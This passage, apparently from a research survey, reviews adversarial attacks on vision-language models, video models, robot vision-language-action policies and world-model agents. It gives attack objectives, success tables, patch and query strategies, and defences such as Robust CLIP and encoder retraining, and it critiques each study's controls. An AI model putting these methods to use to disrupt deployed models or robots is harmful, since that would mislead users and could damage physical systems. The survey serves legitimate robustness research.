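Nie and colleagues tested whether these images also spoil answers to questions. They perturbed 300 photographs from VQA v2 with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and asked six models the questions that belonged to the original photographs. The scores below give partial credit when only some of the people who answered a question agreed with the model:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on perturbed images |
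|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.6% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| Average | 60.7% | 16.1% |

The drop is too large and too consistent to be a quirk of one model, but the exact figures are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2% on clean images, far below the 73.9% of the small LLaVA model in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that the dataset expects answers of a word or two, so a correct full sentence may get no credit. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from changes in how the models phrased their answers. A model that mistakes a toy fire engine for geese may also answer that it can't find a fire engine, which counts as an error but is less harmful than a confident false answer.

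The budget is also generous, and the perturbations changed each pixel value by about 9 levels out of 255 on average. When Nie and colleagues reduced the budget in a related test on image descriptions, average success fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. When magnified, their perturbations show contours of the objects in the target image, and a few models described the perturbed pictures as composites or distorted. The attack seems to work partly by laying a very faint second image over the original, which may be why it transfers to encoders the attacker has never seen.

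### The newest models

Most research on commercial models measures success by whether the model describes the target image when given the perturbed one, rather than by its answers to questions. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked five recent models this way in August 2026, using 1,000 image pairs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their method matches small regions of the two images as well as the overall embedding, and varies brightness and colour balance during the search. They compared it with MPCAttack, another 2026 method, and with M-Attack-V2, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

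| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna appeared more resistant than Claude Opus 5 by more than 40 points under the two older attacks, but by only 20 under the newer one. Much of its apparent resistance was therefore due to the weakness of the older attacks. The same was true of defensive distillation and of the control agents that withstood PGD but not PA-AD.

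Jia and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 75.0% on six slightly older models from the same companies. But they had chosen some of its settings by comparing success rates on those six models, which an attacker could do only by sending the models many images. The August test measures transfer better because its five models were not used to choose the settings.

Newer versions of a model aren't reliably safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that the same attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% of the time on Claude 4.7.

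### Was the judge of success sound?

These rates depend on a second model acting as judge. The attacked model describes both the perturbed image and the target image (in at most 25 words in Jia and colleagues' tests). GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as success. Nie and colleagues use nearly the same procedure. They instruct the judge to ignore fine details and to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details.

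The judge seems to rarely pass unrelated descriptions. Jia and colleagues also ran two older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, which had average success rates of 0.1% and 0.6% on the six commercial models. These rates would have been higher if the judge often passed unrelated descriptions.

Partial matches, which mix details from the two pictures, are the bigger problem. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original shows a toy fire engine and the target shows geese on water. Several models described geese or ducks beside a colourful dock. In another example, sheep from the target appeared inside a vehicle with the Yamaha logo from the original motorboat. A lenient judge can count these descriptions as matches because the main subject is right, even though the model might still correctly answer a question about the vehicle.

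The measured success rate depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that its own attack, the strongest in the comparison, succeeded in only 3.3% to 15.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and several Claude and Gemini models. That threshold is probably too strict, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph may emphasise different things and also score below 0.9. One could check this by having a model describe each clean target twice and counting how often the two descriptions pass.

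Zhao and colleagues report a keyword matching rate as well as the judge model's assessment, so the result depends less on a single model. *Omni-Attack* (2026) is closer to question answering. For questions about text in an image, it uses a language model to generate a plausible wrong answer as the target, and a judge then compares the attacked model's output with the reference text.

Meeting the 0.5 threshold is reasonable evidence that an attacker can change what a commercial model identifies as the main subject of a picture, but not that the attacker can force a specific answer to a specific question. Xu and colleagues required the exact target answer, so their success rates of around 95% and the 66.7% average in the August test measure different things.

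### Models that explain their answers

Some question answering models also explain each answer, which might help a user notice that something is wrong. Yeh, Wu and colleagues tested how stable these explanations are (*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, 2025). In their example, a model answers that a skier is wearing goggles to protect her eyes. When "wearing" is changed to "using" in the question, the model answers that she is using them "to photograph" and explains that she has a camera.

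The question attack replaced words with synonyms and rejected any new question whose sentence embedding had a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original's. The image attack used a diffusion model to remove an object and fill in the background, rather than making small pixel changes. The object had to be mentioned in the human-written explanation but not in the question or answer.

Both attacks made the explanations less similar to the human-written ones. The result for images is hard to interpret because the human-written explanations mention the object that the edit removed. Unless someone rewrote them to fit the edited images, a model that described an edited image accurately would lose points. The result for questions doesn't have this problem, since replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the scene.

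As a defence, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short statement of background knowledge for each question and trained the model to use it. This made explanations more consistent when the wording changed. It offers no obvious protection against pixel perturbations, because the added knowledge depends only on the question. They attacked small models built on DistilGPT2, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current VLMs.

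### Filters, robust encoders and rewording

The simplest defence cleans the image before the model receives it. Jia and colleagues tried six filters against their attack on 100 image pairs. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, about ten points more than on the full set of 1,000, so these pairs were easier to attack than average. JPEG compression reduced success to 80.3%, and reducing each colour channel to 16 levels lowered it to 77.8%. Those levels lie 17 apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so a change of up to 16 still moves many pixels to a neighbouring level. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced success to 60.5%. DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, reduced it the most, to 58.7%. Jia and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to any of the filters, and an attacker who did so would probably succeed more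 often.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models resist attack. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, their attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. The increase may be due to chance, but a language model can't easily use reasoning to recover what the encoder has misrepresented in an image.

That is the argument for protecting the encoder itself. Schlarmann and others proposed the best-known method in *Robust CLIP* (2024). It starts from the original encoder φ₀ and trains a copy φ to

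minimise the average over images x of max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂², with the maximum over all δ within the L∞ budget ε

For each training image, PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the copied encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then updates the copy to reduce this distance. The method needs no labels. Because embeddings of clean images stay close to their old values, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. The method resembles the training that keeps a control policy's output steady, but it protects the embedding and therefore every task that uses it.

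The protection covers a limited range of perturbation sizes. Schlarmann and others trained encoders for budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, while the attacks on commercial models use 16/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that adversarial training is resource-intensive and often takes millions of examples. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains the encoder on perturbed images from the start, then uses perturbed images again while training the whole VLM to follow instructions.

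Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defense that needs less computation and changes only the question. A language model reworded the question, lengthened it, or added a warning that the image was, or might be, adversarial. They report that rewording significantly improved accuracy on perturbed images and that a warning of possible tampering also helped. But in their captioning tests, a random sentence or string at the start of the prompt helped about as much as the warning, so the warning's meaning probably contributes little to the benefit. The attacker had computed each perturbation for one exact prompt, and changing that prompt can weaken the attack.

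Rewording the question is worth trying as a defense because it takes almost no effort, but it gives only modest protection. An attacker who expects it can average the loss over many versions of the question, and an embedding attack doesn't use the question. Nie and colleagues' images spoiled answers even to questions that weren't used to compute the images.

### Perturbing a few frames of a video

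Video raises again the question of how few frames an attacker needs to alter. The early work concerned classifiers that name the action in a clip. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, added up the L2 norms of the perturbations to the separate frames and penalised the sum:

‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δₙ‖₂

This penalty favours concentrating the change in fewer frames. A perturbation of norm 3 in one frame incurs a penalty of 3, while perturbations of norm 1 in nine frames incur a penalty of 9, although both have the same total under the episode budget that Kumar and colleagues use for control. Altering only one frame still fooled the classifier on 59.7% of videos. The classifier's recurrent memory could carry the effect of that frame forward.

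In the black-box setting, *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained an agent to choose which frames to perturb, using the classifier's responses as its reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (2021) took a similar approach. In both papers, the attacker uses reinforcement learning and the victim is an ordinary classifier.

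A VLM that answers questions about a video usually processes only a sample of its frames. Suppose a one-minute video has 1,800 frames and the model uses eight of them. An attacker who perturbs 18 frames at random, or 1% of the video, has about an 8% chance of altering at least one frame the model uses. If the model uses 32 frames, the chance is about 28%. But an attacker who knows which eight frames the model will use can alter its entire visual input by perturbing 0.44% of the video. The share of video frames perturbed is therefore hard to interpret without the share of sampled frames perturbed.

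*CAVALRY-V* (2025) makes the same point about real models, which may sample frames at even intervals, look for scene changes or use a learned measure of importance. A perturbation aimed at certain frames may fail on a model that picks different ones, so CAVALRY-V uses a trained network to perturb every frame. Choosing frames to suit the question can also create a weakness. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) found that a perturbation can change which frames such a sampler keeps, but does not affect sampling at even intervals.

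Perturbing a single frame may have little effect, even if the model samples that frame. According to *VidDoS* (2026), video models largely filter out such perturbations when they combine information over time. Its attack puts the same patch in the same place throughout the video. This is only indirect evidence about question answering, because the attack aims to produce extremely long outputs, not wrong answers. Direct evidence is scarce, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that much less research covers video than still images.

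Sparse attacks on video also work for a different reason from those on control. A wrong action in control can change what the agent sees next, but the frames of a recorded video are fixed whatever the model answers, so there are no action gaps to add up and no unfamiliar states to reach. All the sampled frames feed into one answer, and altering a few is enough only if the answer depends on those frames or the network spreads their effect to the others. For a question about the colour of a car that appears in one sampled frame, the attacker needs to perturb only that frame, but for a question about what a person does throughout the clip, the clean frames can outweigh an altered one.

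Someone attacking a recorded video also has all the frames in advance and doesn't have to keep pace with a live game or robot. Nie and colleagues' method takes four minutes per image, so perturbing eight sampled frames would take about half an hour.

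## 2024 to 2026: perturbing robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), so its image encoder and language model closely resemble those used for visual question answering. Its movements also change the next image it receives, as an agent's actions do in a video game. A VLA can therefore have the weaknesses of both kinds of system, because a perturbed image can cause errors in its encoder and one wrong movement can lead to others.

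### From an image and an instruction to a movement

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a VLA as a VLM (an image encoder, a connecting network and a language model) followed by an action head, which produces the movement. Many VLAs also receive the robot's joint positions and images from several cameras, often including one on the wrist.

For a single arm, a movement is usually seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one to open or close it. OpenVLA, the open model that most of these attacks target, outputs these numbers as discrete tokens. It divides the range of each position and rotation change into 256 equal bins and picks one bin for each, so each movement is a short series of classifications. Other VLAs, such as π0 and RDT, start from random values and refine them over several steps into an action chunk of continuous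 numbers.

Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations and receive no reward. Kos and Song's rule of attacking when the critic expects a high return therefore cannot be applied, and defences that weight mistakes by their Q-values have no direct equivalent. The reinforcement learning results still carry over because a VLA also acts in a closed loop. If a completed task counts as a return of 1 and a failed one as 0, the expected return is the probability of success, and the action gap is the drop in that probability caused by one wrong movement. Imitation learning may also make errors compound more than they do in the Atari agents.

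The attacks below use a patch, which changes a small region of the image as strongly as the attacker likes. An attacker can print the patch and leave it on a table, without editing the robot's images or computing perturbations as fast as the robot makes decisions. Computing the patch still requires some access to a model. The patch stays in the scene throughout the attacked run, so these experiments can't measure how few frames an attacker needs.

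### The first patches against OpenVLA

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, began with a problem that classifiers don't have. If the correct bin is number 100 and the attack makes OpenVLA choose number 101, the model is wrong but the arm moves almost exactly as it should. Their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) therefore aims for the end of the range furthest from the correct bin. For each number it attacks, it minimises

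( Σ p(b) · b/256 − y )²

where p(b) is the probability the model gives to bin b, the sum covers all 256 bins, and y is the far end of the range. With the correct bin at 100, y is 1. Moving all the probability to bin 101 lowers this loss only from 0.371 to 0.367, while moving it to bin 250 lowers it to 0.0005.

They also tried two other objectives. The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) turns the gripper's movement away from its correct direction, and the targeted manipulation attack (TMA) makes the model output a chosen value. To make the patches work from different angles, they randomly rotated and skewed them while computing them.

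The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. Wang and colleagues ran each task 50 times and placed the patches where they didn't hide the robot or the objects. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 28.3% with a patch of random noise. UPA raised the failure rate to 89.7% and the strongest version of UADA raised it to 100%.

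A simple baseline that only made the correct bins less likely caused failure in more than 99% of runs, about as often as UADA and more often than UPA. UADA did better than the corresponding baseline when Wang and colleagues computed the patches on the original OpenVLA model with recordings of real robots, then used them against the LIBERO versions. UADA still caused failure in every run, while the baseline caused failure in 56.4% of runs on the Object suite and 80.0% on Goal. Wang and colleagues call this the "physical" setting, but these runs also took place in the simulator.

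Their targeted attack gives an example of a small action gap. They forced one of the seven numbers to zero, which stops the arm from moving or turning in that way. Blocking movement along the x-axis made 99.5% of runs fail, but blocking rotation about the same axis made only 67.6% fail. They suggest that many tasks don't need that rotation. If so, losing it would often make little difference to whether the robot succeeds.

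### An attack on the encoder, and a defence

UADA needs the gradient through the whole model and depends on OpenVLA's bins. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) avoided both requirements in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* with the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). Like the encoder attacks on VLMs, EDPA targets only the embeddings. The attacker needs the encoders' parameters but not the language model's, and doesn't need to know what kind of arm the model controls.

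The encoder divides an image into N tiles and gives each an embedding. Let pᵢ be the embedding of tile i in the clean image and p′ᵢ its embedding once the patch is in the image. EDPA's first objective is to raise

L₁ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

where cos is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula responds to differences. L₁ is small if each clean tile resembles its own patched version more than it resembles any other tile. Raising it makes the tiles lose their identity, including tiles that the patch doesn't cover.

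The second objective concerns the instruction, which has M tokens with embeddings wⱼ:

L₂ = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

Raising L₂ changes how strongly each tile matches each word, so that "bowl", for example, no longer matches the tiles that show the bowl. The attack brings L₁ and L₂ to a similar scale, then maximises 0.8 L₁ + 0.2 L₂. It computes one patch over many images, so the same patch works throughout a run.

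On LIBERO, EDPA made OpenVLA fail in every run. The average failure rate was 64.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, and 46.1% for π0. Unlike OpenVLA, both models also used a wrist camera. Xu, Koh and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, so the test didn't reproduce how a single object on the table would look from two positions.

Many of the patches resembled parts of a robot arm, as Wang and colleagues had also noticed. Xu, Koh and colleagues suggest that the encoders had overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image. They also suggest that π0 resisted the patches better because its original training included wrist cameras. But the models differ in many other ways, and a later attack, described below, hurt π0 more than OpenVLA-OFT.

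Their defence, like Robust CLIP, retrains only the encoder. Starting from the original encoder E₀, it trains a copy E to minimise

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

averaged over images v. The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images as they were, and the second pulls those of patched images towards them. Training uses every intermediate patch that EDPA produces and restarts the patch from noise every 1,000 steps, which prevents the encoder from learning to ignore just one pattern.

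| Patch in view | Failures, original OpenVLA | Failures, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |

With the retrained encoder, random noise had almost no effect and performance without a patch dropped only slightly, but OpenVLA still failed most of the time under all three attacks. On the Long suite, it failed in 87% to 97% of attacked runs. The defence protected least against UADA, which works on the model's final output and can exploit any weakness left in the encoder. If the attacker computed the patches on the original encoder, an adaptive attack on the retrained one would probably do more damage.

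### Computing a patch from the start of a run

Several papers from 2026 give the attacker less information. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a different group despite the names, let the attacker see only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. The attacker then has to design one fixed patch for all the frames that follow:

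1. The attacker reads the model's attention maps on the last of these frames and puts the patch where the instruction's words direct the most attention.
2. The attacker tries 100 possible directions of movement and finds the one that would bend the gripper's path most sharply.
3. The attacker optimises the patch to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to turn the arm in that direction.

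With 30 frames, the new attack made OpenVLA fail in 81.0% of runs on average, compared with 58.9% for UADA under the same limits on frames and computation. UADA's near-perfect record in earlier tests therefore depended partly on how much data and computation the attacker had. With only 10 frames, the new attack's success rate fell to 58.7%. The 10-frame attack was least effective on the Spatial suite, where the paper suggests that short, tightly constrained movements let the robot correct small errors in time.

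The attack needs gradients and attention maps, so it is still far from a black-box attack. It also takes 47 to 53 seconds on a powerful graphics card. The robot may well finish its task in that time, so the attacker would probably have to compute the patch from one run and use it in a later one.

The failure rates are also hard to compare with those in other papers. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* defines attack success as the share of runs that fail and lists no failure rate without a patch. With 10 frames, 12.0% of runs on the Long suite failed under UADA, but other groups found that OpenVLA fails 46% to 48% of the time on that suite without an attack. The paper may have used only runs that succeed without a patch, since one of its other measures compares completion times with and without an attack.

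### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most optimised patches look like coloured noise, which a person might remove. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made theirs look more natural with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their attack, DURA, adds some noise to an ordinary picture and uses the diffusion model to remove it. After each step, DURA shifts the unfinished picture to bring the robot's output closer to a chosen action, such as staying still. It also repeatedly mixes in the corresponding stage of an undisturbed restoration, so the result doesn't drift too far from a normal picture.

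With white-box access, the attacker gets this direction from the gradient. Otherwise, the attacker makes 2,048 randomly altered versions of the unfinished picture, observes the victim's action for each one, and estimates the direction based on which alterations helped. A full attack repeats this 100 times, for 204,800 queries. A company selling access to a model could notice so many queries, but someone with a copy of the robot could make them in private.

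On LIBERO, DURA made OpenVLA fail in every run with white-box access and in 86.0% of runs with only query access. It also made π0-FAST, a version of π0 with a different action format, fail in every run in both settings.

As a control, Han and colleagues also placed the ordinary picture in the scene before optimising it. OpenVLA failed in 39.5% of those runs, compared with 23.5% without a patch. The no-patch figures are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, so this comparison may mix two set-ups. A rival query-only attack, based on TMA, had a failure rate of 42.3%, which would look moderately successful without the control but is only 2.8 points higher than the rate with the ordinary picture. The universal patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* caused π0-FAST to fail in 26.0% of runs, only about five points more than the ordinary picture did.

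### A textured ball

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put their pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm. They attacked π0 and RDT without gradients, using a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). The attacker chooses a random pattern Δ in which every entry is +1 or −1, adds a small multiple of it to the ball's texture, and observes the robot. The attacker then subtracts the same pattern and repeats the test. The difference gives a rough estimate of the gradient:

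gradient ≈ Δ · [ L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ) ] / 2c

Here P is the texture, c is the size of the change, and L combines task failure, deviation from the normal path, jerky movement and the roughness of the texture. Each update needs only two evaluations, however many pixels the texture has, but the estimate is noisy. The optimisation took about a week on one graphics card.

In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the ball lowered the average success rate over 13 tasks from 76.7% to 36.8% for π0 and from 59.5% to 27.2% for RDT. In a harder mode with varied lighting, materials and irrelevant objects, both models' success rates fell from about 35% to about 2%.

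No test used a plain ball, so it is difficult to say how many of the failures the texture caused. The harder mode cut π0's success rate from 76.7% to 35.7% before the attacker added anything, so the model was already sensitive to unfamiliar scenes. An untextured ball might have caused some of the same failures.

### One patch, five policies

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patch could work on models its maker had never queried. They had full access to FastWAM, a world action model, which both predicts how a scene will change and chooses actions. They optimised a patch to change FastWAM's internal representation just before it is converted into a movement, without targeting a particular wrong movement. They then used the same patch on four other policies.

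The object-associated patch attack (OAPA) places a 25 cm square under an object the robot has to handle. The simulation projects the same square into the main and wrist camera views and hides any part of it behind the arm or other objects. This is more realistic than pasting a separate patch into each image.

The following table shows average success rates over suites or tasks, with failure rates converted to success rates. For DURA, the control is the ordinary picture. The ball's averages are calculated from the results for individual tasks, because the averages printed in the paper differ from the calculated ones by up to 2.4 points.

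| Attack | Victim | Benchmark | Access to the victim | Success, clean | Success, random patch | Success, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | OpenVLA | LIBERO | White-box, related version | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% |
| EDPA | OpenVLA | LIBERO | Encoders | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| EDPA | OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | Encoders | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| EDPA | π0 | LIBERO | Encoders | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |
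| First 30 frames | OpenVLA | LIBERO | Gradients and attention maps | Not given | None | 19.0% |
| DURA | OpenVLA | LIBERO | Queries | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| DURA | π0-FAST | LIBERO | Queries | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Textured ball | RDT | RoboTwin, easy | Queries | 59.5% | None | 27.2% |
| Textured ball | π0 | RoboTwin, easy | Queries | 76.7% | None | 36.8% |
| OAPA | FastWAM | LIBERO | White-box | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
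| OAPA | LaWAM | LIBERO | None | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| OAPA | Cosmos Policy | LIBERO | None | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OAPA | OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | None | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| OAPA | π0 | LIBERO | None | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer. They ran each policy 400 times per condition, with a random patch in the same positions as a control. On the four policies the attacker had no access to, the optimised patch lowered success by 38 to 52 points more than the random one. The effect was largest on π0 and smallest on OpenVLA-OFT, the reverse of their order under EDPA, so a policy's resistance to one kind of patch poorly predicts its resistance to another.

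The patch's placement mattered about as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to the lower right of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24.3% to 77.0%, slightly higher than with a random patch under the object. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose to 85.5%, close to its 87.5% with the random patch.

Liu and colleagues also put the patch under the second object in six tasks that involved two movable objects. Across the five policies, 290 of 300 runs failed. In 253 of those failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly, and the videos showed that most failures happened while it handled the second. A patch that is in the scene throughout the run can therefore cause most of its failures during one stage, as the theory of uneven action gaps would predict. Another possible explanation is that the patch fills much more of the wrist camera's view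 once the gripper comes close. They report no results for a random patch in this test, so it isn't clear how many of the failures required an optimised pattern.

### Why the random patch matters

An unfamiliar object can confuse a robot without being optimised to do so, and the table shows how much the effect varies. A random patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 points in Wang and colleagues' tests and by 21 points in those of Xu, Koh and colleagues. Xu, Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their patches sometimes covered important objects, whereas Wang and colleagues chose positions to avoid this. FastWAM's success rate fell the most, by 33 points on average and by 51 on the Long suite.

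A control from one study therefore can't replace a missing control in another. The attacks that reduce success to zero are convincing because OpenVLA still succeeded at least half the time with the random patches tested in the same studies. A random object in an unfavourable place could produce a gap as large as the textured ball's, which was 32 to 40 points in the easier mode.

### Trials on physical robots

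Five of these groups also tested their attacks on real robots, where printing, lighting and camera angle can weaken a pattern.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* gives the clearest figures. An industrial ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA attempted two tasks, each 50 times without a patch and 50 times with an 18 cm printed patch facing the overhead camera. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. Chance can't plausibly explain these drops, but the paper reports no trials with a random printed patch. The optimised pattern probably caused much of the effect, since most random patches did far less damage in simulation.

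Yang and colleagues printed their ball and tested it on five tasks with a two-armed Aloha robot. Average success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. They don't state the number of runs, and again there was no plain ball for comparison.

Wang and colleagues, who started this line of work, ran 100 trials over three tasks on a UR10e arm and reported an attack success rate of over 43%. Their main results include neither the failure rate without an attack nor a random-patch control for these trials. OpenVLA failed in 28% and 42% of the unattacked runs on the ROKAE arm, so if the 43% counts every failure, many of those failures might have happened without the attack.

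Han and colleagues showed a Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This sequence makes a coincidence less likely, but it covers only one task, and they don't say how many runs they did. Liu and colleagues report that both of their printed patches disrupted real robots, but they give no numbers for this in the main paper.

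None of these reports describes a physical trial with an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same position. A scrambled version of the patch would be a good control, because it would keep the same colours and hide the same parts of the scene.

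## 2026: what remains after the perturbation stops

A patch that stays in view for a whole run can make a robot fail by distorting each movement and by leaving the arm and the objects in positions from which the task may be harder to finish. The robot experiments described so far kept the patch in the scene throughout, so they can't separate these two effects. Two studies from 2026 stopped the perturbation partway through an episode and measured what happened next. One also spread the perturbation over scattered frames. Both provide evidence about recoverability, the chance that a policy still completes its task once the perturbation has gone.

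### Agents that carry a memory

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four world-model agents: Dreamer and three variants called R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who defined the state-adversarial decision process.) These agents don't act on the latest image alone. They keep an internal state with two parts, a recurrent memory h and an estimate z of the current situation, and update it at every step:

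1. The agent updates h from its previous state and its last action, and predicts what z should now be. This prediction is a probability distribution p, called the prior.
2. The agent encodes the new image and uses it to correct the prediction. The corrected distribution q is the posterior.
3. The agent draws z from q. One network, the actor, chooses an action from z and h, and a critic reads the same numbers.

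A perturbed image therefore changes z, and through z it changes the memory that later decisions depend on. Zhang, Tan and colleagues express this with a chain of matrices, but a version with a single number shows the idea. Let m be the error in the memory and d the error that a perturbation adds at step t:

mₜ = a · mₜ₋₁ + dₜ

The constant a is the share of an old error that remains after one update. Four clean frames reduce an error to 6% of its original size if a is 0.5, and to 66% if a is 0.9. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models*, used perturbations correlated across time against Dreamer and an older world-model agent.

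### Five targets inside the agent

All the main attacks are white-box. Each searches within an L∞ budget for an image that maximises one of five quantities. Two of these quantities use the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

| Attack | Quantity the attacker maximises | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy divergence | KL(clean policy ‖ attacked policy) | The agent chooses different actions |
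| Policy entropy | Entropy of the attacked policy | The agent's actions become more random |
| Value suppression | −V | The critic rates the situation as bad |
| Latent drift | ‖z − z_clean‖² + ‖h − h_clean‖² | The internal state moves away from the correct one |
| Dynamics consistency | KL(q ‖ p) | The new image contradicts the agent's prediction |

The tests covered ten robot manipulation tasks from MetaWorld and ten control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, from the DeepMind Control Suite. With four agents, that makes 80 combinations of agent and task. Value suppression did the most damage in 32 of them, policy entropy in 28, policy divergence in 12, and latent drift and dynamics consistency in four each. The abstract's claim that attacks on the internal state can be as damaging as attacks on the policy holds in some cases, but attacks on the simpler targets usually did more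 damage.

These agents use the critic to train the actor, so lowering the critic's estimate during play doesn't directly change an action. Value suppression still works, probably because both networks read the same internal state. To make the critic rate a good situation as bad, the perturbation has to alter that state, and the actor then responds to the altered version.

The ranking may also depend on where the search starts. As Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe it, the attack starts from the unaltered frame. There, the divergence and drift are at or near their minimum of zero, so their gradients give little direction beyond that from the random draw of z. The value and entropy attacks have a useful gradient from the first step. This difference can't explain why the dynamics attack did poorly, because that attack doesn't have the same problem.

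Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed the others, but Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this on only one task, in which an arm has to reach a target. Perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE transferred best, and those computed on Dreamer did noticeably less damage.

### Reading the score

To combine results from several budgets, Zhang, Tan and colleagues plot the agent's return against ε and measure the area under the curve. They divide this by a perfect agent's area, using a top score of 1,000 for the control tasks and a success rate of 1 for MetaWorld. The result, called nAUC, is 1 if the agent performs perfectly at every budget.

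The curve includes the return at a budget of zero, so no attack can bring nAUC down to zero. In the timing tests, which used budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the unattacked return accounts for a sixth of the weight. An attack that cut the return to zero at the other three budgets would still leave a score of about 0.16. The paper calls the score "clean-normalized", but the divisor is the same for every agent. Without an attack, Dreamer-Pro averaged 859 on the control tasks and Dreamer averaged 943, so Dreamer-Pro starts with a lower score.

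The budgets are large compared with those in earlier work on control. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.04 is about 10 brightness levels and 0.12 is about 31, whereas the Atari defences described earlier faced changes of one to five levels. But the multi-step attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel reached its limit only if all ten steps pushed it the same way. A more thorough search might do more damage at the same budget.

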